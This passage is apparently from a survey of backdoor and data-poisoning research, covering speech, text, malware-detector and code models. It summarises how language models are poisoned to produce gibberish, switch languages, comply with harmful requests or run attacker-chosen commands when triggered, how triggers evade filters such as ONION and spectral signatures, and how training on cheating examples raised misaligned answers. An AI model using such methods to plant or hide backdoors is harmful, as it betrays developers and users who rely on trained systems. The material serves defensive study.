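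*v* = (*f*(*x*₁) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ)) / *n*.

When someone later calls with a recording *x*, the system accepts it if the similarity between *f*(*x*) and *v* is above a threshold. The customer may never have appeared in the training data, so an attacker has no target label to put on the poisoned examples.

*Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2020) predicted that if an attacker added the same trigger to recordings of every training speaker, hoping it would match anybody, the network would either fail to learn the trigger or lose much of its ability to tell people apart. This attack needs one trigger to be close to the features of every speaker, while training pushes different speakers' features apart.

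They instead sorted the training speakers into 20 groups with similar voices and gave each group its own faint tone, which they added to 15% of the group's recordings. The network learns to place each tone near the voices of its group. A new customer's voice will often resemble one of the groups, so the attacker plays all 20 tones in turn and succeeds if the system accepts any of them.

The error rate in the table is the average of the share of impostors accepted and the share of genuine speakers rejected.

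| Dataset and network | Error rate, honest training | One trigger: success | One trigger: error rate | 20 triggers: success | 20 triggers: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, d-vector | 4.3% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 63.5% | 5.3% |
| TIMIT, x-vector | 3.1% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 47.3% | 4.0% |
| VoxCeleb, d-vector | 12.0% | 99.5% | 21.1% | 52.0% | 13.0% |
| VoxCeleb, x-vector | 11.3% | 2.5% | 19.7% | 45.0% | 15.7% |

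The single trigger worked only once, on a network whose error rate had nearly doubled. The 20 tones got past verification for about half of the enrolled speakers, compared with at most 4% on networks without a backdoor.

However, *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) criticises this approach because it can take up to 25 attempts, which a real system would rarely allow. If a system locked the account after three attempts and only one of the 20 tones worked for each vulnerable customer, the best success rate in the table would fall from 63.5% to about 9.5%. *MASTERKEY* (2023) tries to avoid the problem with a single universal trigger that imitates normal speech, and tests it against 310 people who were not in the training data.

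### Speech language models

Newer systems connect speech to a language model, which can then transcribe a recording or answer questions about it. *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) studied one with three parts. An audio encoder turns the recording into features, a small connector converts these into inputs for the language model, and the language model writes the answer. Training left the language model's weights fixed but could adjust small add-on modules called adapters.

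Fortier and colleagues used a 220-millisecond typewriter click as the trigger. When they trained the whole system on poisoned data, the backdoor affected its output in all four tasks.

| Task | Output the attacker wanted | Poisoned share of the whole set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | A fixed sentence | About 5% | 99.2% |
| Emotion | "Angry" | About 8.3% | 99.3% |
| Gender | "Female" | About 5% | About 95% |
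| Age | 25 | About 10% | About 94% |

One click was enough for every task except transcription, which required clicks throughout the recording. Accuracy on clean recordings changed little on most tasks but fell by four points on the gender task.

They then poisoned one part at a time to find where the backdoor forms. They also moved parts of a fully backdoored system into a new one and trained the new system's remaining parts on clean data.

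| What was poisoned | Success, transcription | Success, emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder only, other parts fixed and clean | 95.9% | 100% |
| Connector only, other parts fixed and clean | 59.0% | 95.9% |
| Adapters only, other parts fixed and clean | 0% | 49.6% |
| Encoder reused, other parts retrained on clean data | 0% | 99.9% |
| Connector reused, other parts retrained on clean data | 0% | 19.1% |
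| Adapters reused, other parts retrained on clean data | 0% | 17.2% |

A system without a backdoor wrongly answered "angry" 13.8% of the time, so the last two emotion figures are barely above the baseline.

The encoder is clearly the most important part, and the emotion result is worrying because developers often download encoders that other people have trained. The results probably differ between the tasks because the outputs do. "Angry" is an ordinary answer, so if an encoder makes a click resemble angry speech, any clean model that has learned to recognise anger will label the click as angry. But the attacker's sentence never occurs in the clean data, so the retrained parts don't learn to produce it.

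Fortier and colleagues tried to remove the emotion backdoor from the reused encoder by fine-tuning it (training it further) on clean data. Updating the last 15 of its 24 layers lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.9% to 95.4%, which is surprising because the poisoned training had changed only those layers. Updating all 24 lowered it to 19.1% and kept accuracy on clean recordings at 69%. Fine-tuning on a different emotion dataset also lowered the success rate to between 16% and 21%, but accuracy on the original dataset fell to about 22%.

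More recent results also vary with the model. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used a particular person's natural voice as the trigger, so the attacker does not need to play anything. Their attacker controls the fine-tuning as well as the data. With two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech, a backdoored Whisper replaced 90.2% of the actor Judi Dench's utterances with a fixed phrase, and between 49.9% and 67.7% of the utterances of four other actors. Fine-tuning the backdoored Whisper on unrelated clean speech reduced the success rate to 2.3% or less for the two actors they tested. On Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that takes audio directly, the same kind of fine-tuning lowered it from 41.8% to 19.2% for one actor and only from 50.9% to 45.7% for the other.

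### Defences tested on audio

Several defences check each recording submitted to the trained model. STRIP mixes the recording with many others and compares the model's answers. The answers should vary if the recording is clean, but a strong trigger keeps producing the target label.

Xin and Lv adapted STRIP to audio by fixing the relative loudness of the mixed recordings. When set to wrongly flag 5% of clean commands, it missed at most 10% of those with a trigger. They then trained a second network to erase the trigger from the spectrogram, which reduced the attack success rate from about 99% to less than 10%, roughly the level of chance with ten classes. The model correctly recognised between 61% and 95% of the cleaned commands. The results were worst when the trigger was random noise, because it overlaps with speech. Training the second network requires matching examples with and without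 the trigger, which a defender may not have.

STRIP is much weaker when the trigger is a property of the speech. Ye and colleagues found that it could not separate recordings with a changed speed from clean ones, presumably because the mixture no longer has a single consistent speed. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, reduced the model's clean accuracy from about 91% to 67% for the speed attack, but the attack still succeeded 99% of the time. Randomly removing neurons from the last layer stopped the attack only when it also ruined clean accuracy.

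Wang and colleagues therefore designed their detector, STEP, to also check for the opposite symptom, an answer that changes too easily. It applies mild distortions, such as noise or a different room echo, which should not change the model's answer for clean speech but often disable a delicate trigger. The table gives the probability that each detector ranks a random recording with the trigger as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing would score 50%.

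| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Steady tone | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Everyday sound | 100% | 99.85% |
| High-frequency tone | 99.97% | 100% |
| Raised pitch hiding a short sound | 91.61% | 97.34% |
| Audio effects | 88.42% | 94.96% |
| Emotional tone | 76.56% | 97.65% |
| Room echo | 76.23% | 95.67% |

Two detectors designed for images, NEO and SCALE-UP, scored about 50% on all seven. SCALE-UP checks whether a model's answer stays the same when the input is amplified, but many audio models first adjust every recording to a standard volume, which undoes the amplification. On a speaker verification model without that adjustment, SCALE-UP scored above 98% against the attack by Zhai and colleagues, and STEP scored 99.8%.

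STEP also caught every successful attack in a test with 180 recordings played over a loudspeaker, though the recordings covered only three triggers. It must query the model 26 times for each recording, and Wang and colleagues did not test it on transcription. For Whisper, Krčo and colleagues cite *Hidden in Plain Sound* as evidence that software that detects when someone is speaking can weaken a trigger made of everyday sounds. Such software would not remove a trigger that is part of the voice.

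These defences look for the trigger in new recordings, whereas activation clustering looks for poisoned examples in the training set. A plot by Ye and colleagues hints that clustering could work on audio too. It showed the features of recordings from ten speakers, and the recordings with a changed speed or tempo formed their own cluster, whoever was speaking.

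## How are text classifiers and language models backdoored?

Attackers have less room to hide a trigger in text than in images or sound. A pixel can change by one step out of 255, and a tone can be quieter than the background noise, but a word is either present or absent. Text models split their input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up a list of numbers for each one. Someone who contributes data can choose the tokens but can't adjust the numbers, so text has no equivalent of a cartoon cat blended into an image at 2% opacity.

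A text trigger doesn't have to still work after being captured by a camera or microphone. A sentence pasted into a review form normally reaches the model exactly as the attacker typed it. But the trigger may have to get past people who read the training set, and filters that check both the training set and new inputs.

### Inserted sentences and odd words

The most obvious trigger is a whole sentence. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) attacked an LSTM, a network that processes text word by word and updates a running memory, which had the task of sorting film reviews into positive and negative. They inserted a sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" at a random place in some negative reviews, relabelled these as positive, and added them to 10,000 ordinary training reviews. They measured the attack success rate for triggers of different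 lengths.

| Poisoned reviews | Share of the whole set | Share of the target class | 5 words | 10 words | 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 0.5% | About 1% | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 | About 1% | About 2% | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 | About 2% | About 4% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 500 | About 5% | About 9% | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Clean accuracy was between 83.5% and 84.4%, compared with 84.5% without poisoning. A longer trigger sentence helped most when there were few poisoned reviews, much as a stronger trigger reduced the number of poisoned emails needed in the toy spam filter. The lowest success rates slightly overstate the backdoor's effect, because a model with 84.5% accuracy probably classifies about 15% of negative reviews as positive without any backdoor.

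A single meaningless token can also be a trigger, as in "I really love cf this film". Like the odd character in the toy spam filter, "cf" hardly ever occurs in clean text. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) used such tokens to backdoor language models that others would download and fine-tune. In most of the sentiment tests, the attack still worked almost every time after fine-tuning, and the token's position hardly mattered. Spam detection was the hardest task to attack. But the attacker in this paper controls the model's weights, and one version of the attack changes the training loss to help the backdoor last.

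### Sentence structures and writing styles

Odd tokens and repeated sentences are easy to spot, so later attacks rephrased the text instead of adding to it. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a sentence structure as the trigger. Software rewrote the poisoned examples so that each began with a subordinate clause. For instance, "The film drags if you know the book" would become "If you know the book, the film drags."

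They chose this structure because it made up only 0.01% of the sentences in their collection of film reviews. In a preliminary test it succeeded 96.9% of the time. A plain subject-and-verb structure, which made up 32% of the sentences, succeeded 88.9% of the time and left clean accuracy almost four points lower. As with the toy filter, a trigger works less well if clean data already contain it. This may limit the attack in practice, because ordinary English sentences often open with "if" or "when". A model trained on more varied text would either learn from many correctly labelled examples of the trigger or misclassify many harmless sentences.

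The attack also used far more poisoned data than Dai and Chen's. Poisoned sentences made up 20% of the whole training set in the main tests. If the classes were equally common, poisoned sentences would make up around 30% of the target class for film reviews and 44% to 50% for news articles, which had four classes.

A writing style can also serve as a trigger. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi and colleagues (2021) proposed attacks that rewrite a text in another style, so that "this film is a joy" might become "verily, this film is a joy to behold". According to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), the version that imitates the Bible or poetry succeeds more than 90% of the time. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) reported success rates of at least 97% for a biblical style on several generative language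 models, although in their setup the attacker supplies the finished model.

### Filtering out improbable words

One way to find an odd word is to ask a language model how probable each word is in its context. If the probabilities of the *n* words in a sentence are *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, the sentence's perplexity is

(*P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A sentence in which every word had a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity.

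Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, turned this into a filter. It computes the perplexity *p*₀ of the whole sentence, then removes each word in turn and computes the perplexity *p*ᵢ of what remains. The word's suspicion score is

*f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ,

and the filter deletes every word whose score is above a threshold before passing the sentence to the classifier. Suppose a sentence has nine ordinary words with a probability of 1 in 20 each, and one odd token with a probability of one in a million. If removing a word does not affect the probabilities of the others, the scores are as follows.

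| Word removed | Perplexity of the remaining text | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | – |
| The odd token | 20 | 39 |
| An ordinary word | 67 | −8 |

ONION makes mistakes on real sentences. In a test on 912 film-review sentences with rare-word triggers, it removed the trigger from 690, and the attack succeeded on 18% of those. It missed the trigger in the other 222, and the attack succeeded on all of them. Overall, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 38%. The filter also deleted at least one word from 29% of clean sentences, but this lowered accuracy on clean text by only about one percentage point.

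Qi, Li and colleagues then ran the filter against three kinds of trigger. The victim in the tests below was BERT, a pretrained language model, which they had fine-tuned as a classifier. They also mixed 40 poisoned sentences of each kind with 160 genuine ones and asked people to pick out the altered ones. The table gives detection as an F1 score, which is 100 if people find every altered sentence with no false alarms.

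| Trigger | People's detection score | Film reviews, no filter | Film reviews, ONION | News, no filter | News, ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 72.5 | 100% | 40.3% | 100% | 52.3% |
| Inserted sentence | 86.8 | 100% | 81.3% | 100% | 36.6% |
| Sentence structure | 9.9 | 98.2% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 97.7% |

ONION had almost no effect on the structural trigger. The filter looks for a single word whose removal makes the text more fluent, and a rearranged sentence contains no such word. Sentences with the structural trigger had a lower average perplexity (187) than genuine ones (224), partly because the attackers had discarded clumsy rewrites. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) states that a change in perplexity no longer reveals the trigger.

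An inserted sentence can partly escape detection for a similar reason. Deleting one word from "I watched this movie" may make the text less fluent, even though the whole sentence is out of place. People caught this trigger most often, presumably because they saw the same sentence repeatedly.

Rewriting the input is a more general defence, but it reduces accuracy. When Qi, Li and colleagues translated film reviews into Chinese and back, the attack success rate fell to 50% for rare-word triggers but only to 92% for the structural trigger. Rewriting every sentence to have a common structure lowered the structural trigger's rate to 62%. The two defences reduced the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by seven and ten points respectively, and Qi, Li and colleagues considered both impractical.

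A defender who has the training set can look for the poisoned examples directly. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (Chen and Dai, 2020) measures how individual words change an LSTM's internal activations, uses these changes to identify likely trigger words, and removes the training texts that contain them. This works better for triggers made of particular words than for triggers based on structure or style. Defences still have to handle all of these, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests its method against rare tokens, an inserted phrase and the same structural trigger.

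### When the target is a behaviour

A generative language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, produces text one token at a time rather than choosing from a list of labels. It is trained to give a high probability to the next token in the training text. An attacker therefore chooses a target behaviour, such as switching to German or running a particular command, instead of a target label. The attack success rate is then the share of prompts with the trigger that produce this behaviour.

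Developers first pretrain a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, they fine-tune it on good answers and reward it for preferred or correct ones. Outsiders can reach the web text more easily than the post-training data, but any poison they add is a tiny part of the whole, and clean post-training may erase what the model learned from it.

### About 250 documents

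Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied the first problem in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the weights and constants that training adjusts). Larger models received more clean text, at the usual rate of about 20 tokens per parameter, though some of the smaller models received half or double that amount. The number of poisoned documents was 100, 250 or 500, regardless of model size.

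The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without post-training, by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed.

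The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen rather than on the poisoning rate, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

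However, producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and 250 documents may not be enough to teach a more complicated one. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. In the German experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

### A backdoor that survived clean post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both a more dangerous behaviour and the second problem. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model on only clean data to act as an agent that writes commands for a computer to run. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

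The two triggers tested were a rare string and any file path containing a particular company's name. The attacker would have to place the rare string somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The file paths would occur in ordinary requests on that company's computers, so the attacker would not need to insert the trigger.

Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt. For their main measure, they counted an attack as successful if at least one of the 32 contained the malicious command. The table also gives the share of individual responses that contain it. All figures are averages over three training runs, measured after post-training.

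| Parameters | File path, at least one of 32 | File path, single response | Rare string, at least one of 32 | Rare string, single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

A single request therefore sets off the backdoor about half the time, not 92.7% of the time. Hu and colleagues defend the more generous measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is fair for a widely used agent, but repeated tries help less than one might expect from the single-try rate. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of success, 32 tries would work on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure is 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated in certain prompts or training runs.

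Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, at most 0.06% of responses contained the command, and models without poisoning never produced it.

Post-training made the backdoor more visible instead of removing it. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the success rate over 32 tries was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning on example answers, 91.3% after training on preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The pretraining rate varied between runs, from 1.3% to 85.0%. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase after pretraining to the model learning the chat format only during fine-tuning.

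The results above come from poisoned text written as ordinary prose, which states the link between trigger and command as if it were a fact. When the poisoned text instead consisted of sample conversations showing the behaviour, the 92.7% figure dropped to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned way of responding more easily than a learned belief. A filter that searches web text for suspicious conversations would miss the more effective attack.

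### A fixed number or a fixed share?

Attacks become harder as models and their training sets grow if an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training text, but not if a fixed number of documents is enough. The last row of the table uses a round figure chosen for illustration.

| Training text | Poisoned tokens at a share of 0.1% | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 12 million | 0.0035% |
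| 260 billion tokens | 260 million | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 10 billion | 0.000004% |

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned examples fixed while the clean data grew with the model. Their results suggest that a fixed number is enough to plant a backdoor even as the clean data grows, at least for simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters.

Hu and colleagues fixed the poisoned share at 0.1% and used the same amount of training text for every model, so each was trained on about 100 million poisoned tokens. Their comparison shows that larger models learned the backdoor better from the same data. It does not show whether an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of a larger training set, or whether 100 million tokens would still be enough.

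They did lower the share in a few single runs with the largest model and the rare string. Over 32 tries, the success rate was 20.0% at a share of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The smallest share was 2,500 short documents with about 500,000 tokens in total. This barely worked, although a similar amount of poisoned text, 420,000 tokens, reliably produced a different behaviour, gibberish, in the other study. The figure of 250 documents is best read as evidence that the required number need not grow with the training set, not as the number every attack needs.

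Both studies suggest that size alone will not protect larger models. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they are extrapolating from 4 billion parameters.

### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

In these experiments, clean data at worst failed to protect the model. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which the backdoor appeared only after they added clean data.

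Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. They told Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it wrote contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. But when they fine-tuned another copy on the same lists mixed with 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and always answered other prompts in English.

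The additional training steps do not explain this, because training for equally long on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. With 30,000 lists in total, the rate was highest, at 58.7%, when 30% were poisoned, and it was zero when all or none were.

Clarke and colleagues tested a white-square trigger on handwritten digits. They took a network that could already read digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that carried the square and the label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network could fit the 7 labels by learning either that the square means 7 or that the shapes of 0 to 4 do. When they put the square on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network called only 9.8% of them a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the square ruled out the second explanation, and the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number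 of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%.

The toy spam filter behaves similarly. The clean emails keep its weight on content from shifting. Without them, training would change that weight as much as the weight on the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model of the effect. It predicts that the fraction of the trait which appears when a prompt contains the trigger is

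*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q*·*n*꜀)),

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task (here, continuing lists) and to the trigger. The model assumes that *a* is much smaller than *c*, because the task makes up far more of each prompt than a name does. Finally, *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. With their illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives:

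| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity *q* | Predicted fraction *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.06 |

The experiments mostly follow this pattern. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. But the formula does not explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones. It also does not cover extreme dilution, where adding even more clean data weakened the backdoor again.

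The effect can occur without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and gets one of 208 obsolete names. When a prompt mentioned Michael, the model then answered unrelated questions in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users get current bird names raised this to 71.9%, although the language model judging the answers was lenient. In the poisoned examples for a third test, a model cheated on tasks when instructed only to pass the grading script. After training on those examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under that instruction were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the mixture, 15.7% of the answers were misaligned.

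Souly and colleagues saw no such strengthening when they fine-tuned a chat model with more clean data, possibly because their training sets already contained a contrast. For every harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer, they included a harmful request without the trigger that was refused.

Clarke and colleagues worked with two fairly small language models, mostly trained only small add-on modules, and did not test pretraining. The German backdoor also failed to appear when they used a simpler training algorithm. Even so, the result undermines the practice of checking a batch of data from an outside supplier by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone and seeing whether it misbehaves. A safer test would mix the batch with clean examples of the same task. They also suggest removing features that identify each example's source, such as a supplier's template, before combining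 data from several sources, but they have not tested this.

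## What does poisoned training data do to malware detectors and code models?

Companies that make malware detectors train them on files from strangers, some of whom write malware. According to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), such a company needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files and gets many of them from threat feeds, platforms to which anyone can submit a file for scanning. Malware authors can therefore put a trigger into the files they submit, and later into the programs that the trained detector examines, without breaking into any system.

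Antivirus programs on the platform assign the labels, so the attack has to be clean-label. The attacker submits harmless programs that contain the trigger, and the detector learns to associate the trigger with safe programs. The attacker then adds the trigger to malware.

### A trigger that a working program can carry

The detectors in this study extract a list of properties from a file, such as its size and number of sections, and classify the list without running the file. (Researchers also call these properties features, but they are the model's inputs, not the activations of its last hidden layer.) The trigger is a particular combination of values for some of these properties.

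Severi and colleagues estimated how strongly each property of a program pushes a model towards "harmless" or "malicious", and used the estimates to design two kinds of trigger. A weak-spot trigger sets influential properties to values that have little effect on the model's decision either way. A blended trigger copies a combination of values that many harmless programs already have.

In images, a model hardly learned the trigger from correctly labelled examples unless the attacker also made the pictures hard to classify. A weak-spot trigger can make programs hard to classify without any other change. When harmless programs carried this trigger, a neural network trained on clean data often recognised almost none of them as harmless, so a network trained on those programs had to rely on the trigger to learn their labels. A blended trigger doesn't have this effect. Some of its success may come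 from making malware look ordinary, which could fool even a model without a backdoor.

The table shows the attack success rate for malware that the detector recognised before the attack. The Windows data came from EMBER, a public collection with 600,000 labelled training files, half of them harmless. The PDF collection had 10,000 files and the Android collection about 129,000 apps.

| Files | Classifier | Poisoned share of the whole set | Poisoned share of the harmless class | Properties in the trigger | Attack success rate |
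|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs | Decision trees (LightGBM) | 0.25% | 0.5% | 8 of 2,351 | 69% |
| Windows programs | Decision trees (LightGBM) | 1% | 2% | 8 of 2,351 | 97% |
| Windows programs | Neural network | 1% | 2% | 32 of 2,351 | 95% |
| PDFs | Random forest | 1.5% | About 3% | 30 of 135 | 79% |
| Android apps | Linear SVM | 2% | About 2% | 30 of about 545,000 | 57% |

Accuracy on ordinary Windows files and Android apps barely changed. The success rates in the Windows rows are higher than a real attacker could expect, because the tests let any property take any value found in harmless files. A real program has to keep working, and the tool that Severi and colleagues built to edit Windows programs could freely control only 17 of the 2,351 properties. With triggers limited to these 17 and 1% of the whole training set poisoned, the success rate against the decision trees was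 44% for a weak-spot trigger and 17% for a blended one.

They also tested whether edited programs still worked, using 100 harmless programs and 100 pieces of malware. For the decision-tree trigger, the tool successfully edited 75 of the harmless programs, and all 75 still counted as harmless when run. Only 47 of the malware samples could be given the trigger and still behave maliciously. This is enough for an attacker who can choose which files to use or write new ones to suit the trigger.

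The attacker needs to know which properties the detector uses, but not which model it runs. A trigger designed on the neural network lowered the decision trees' accuracy on malware with the trigger by about 82 points, again with 1% of the training set poisoned and no limit on which properties the attacker could change. Severi and colleagues also tested an attacker who could change only 17 properties, had access to a different model and a fifth of the training data, and used a blended trigger. Under these combined restrictions, accuracy fell by only about 11 points with 1% of the set poisoned and by up to 40 points with 4%.

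### Filtering out the poisoned files

Decision trees have no activations, so activation clustering can't be applied to them directly. Severi and colleagues adapted it by grouping the harmless files by their 32 most important properties, using HDBSCAN, which looks for dense clusters. They also applied spectral signatures, which score examples along an unusual direction of variation, to the same 32 properties. The third defence, an isolation forest, looks for files that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest.

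These are the results for the decision trees, with 6,000 poisoned files and the 17 editable properties:

| Defence | Weak-spot trigger: poisoned files removed | Clean harmless files removed | Attack success rate | Blended trigger: poisoned files removed | Clean harmless files removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44% | – | – | 17% |
| HDBSCAN | 3,372 | 93,430 | 29% | 1,607 | 115,282 | 16% |
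| Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 33% | 328 | 45,000 | 21% |
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 1% | 204 | 8,927 | 16% |

The spectral signatures defence discarded 15% of the files labelled harmless, but it caught no more poisoned files than a random 15% would have, which is about 900. Against the blended trigger, both spectral signatures and HDBSCAN caught fewer poisoned files than a random selection of the same size. Harmless software is so varied that it forms many dense clusters of its own, and a cluster of poisoned files doesn't stand out.

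The isolation forest removed every file with the weak-spot trigger, but it also removed about 4% of the clean harmless files. It worked only when it was given just the 32 most important properties. Given all 2,351, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. So the defender has to guess correctly that the attacker will use important properties.

None of the defences could isolate the files with the blended trigger, and Severi and colleagues emphasise its stealth. However, it was also much less effective in this test, letting through only about one in six pieces of malware. An attacker who can edit only a few properties seems to have to choose between an effective trigger and one that is hard to find.

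### Dead code and renamed variables

Code models are also trained on strangers' files. Developers collect much of the source code from public sites such as GitHub, where an attacker can create a repository and buy stars to make it look popular. A trigger in code has to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, or ordinary software tests might reveal it.

One possible trigger for a code model is dead code, lines that have no effect on what the program does. The attacker can insert the same lines every time (a fixed trigger) or generate different ones from a set of grammatical rules (a grammatical trigger). In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) renamed variables instead. For each function, they chose new names that would push the prediction of a small model of their own towards the attacker's output. This adaptive trigger requires no knowledge of the victim's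 model.

All three triggers worked almost every time without data filtering, but some were much easier to detect than others. The table gives the share of poisoned examples each method found when the task was to write a short summary of a function.

| Detector | Fixed dead code | Grammatical dead code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 94.7% | 95.0% | 1.4% |
| ONION, 5% poisoned | 91.3% | 89.0% | 2.6% |
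| Human reviewers | 100% | 88.9% | 4.5% |

Renamed variables were easier to detect when the model had to predict a function's name, but spectral signatures found only 29.8% of them. Activation clustering separated the poisoned examples poorly for all three triggers. That may be because it examines one class at a time, and free-form summaries don't fall into classes.

Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated dead code makes the poisoned examples cluster in feature space, while individually chosen variable names leave them scattered among the clean ones. The human test had only three participants, but they also spent much longer on the renamed variables, 126 minutes compared with 44 and 67 for the dead code.

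### Tuning spectral signatures for code

Many of these detection results rely on settings inherited from earlier work. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether better settings would help. They attacked CodeBERT, a code model they trained to summarise Python functions, with the same three kinds of trigger, poisoning 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole training set. They tried 28 versions of the defence against each of these nine attacks. Each time, they removed the suspicious examples, retrained the model and measured how often the attack still worked, compared with 100% of the time without a defence.

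At the 1% poisoning rate, the defence's usual settings already stopped all three attacks. The table gives the attack success rates after the defence at the higher poisoning rates.

| Trigger | 5% poisoned, usual settings | 5% poisoned, best settings | 10% poisoned, usual settings | 10% poisoned, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 98.3% | 28.1% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical dead code | 100% | 4.3% | 100% | 99.0% |
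| Renamed variables | 0% | 0% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

Le and colleagues report an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points over the six attacks for which they consider the usual settings suboptimal. The success rate differs for only five of the six, and the average improvement over all nine attacks is about 28 points. This is a best case, because they picked the best settings after seeing the results, and a defender wouldn't know the trigger or the poisoning rate.

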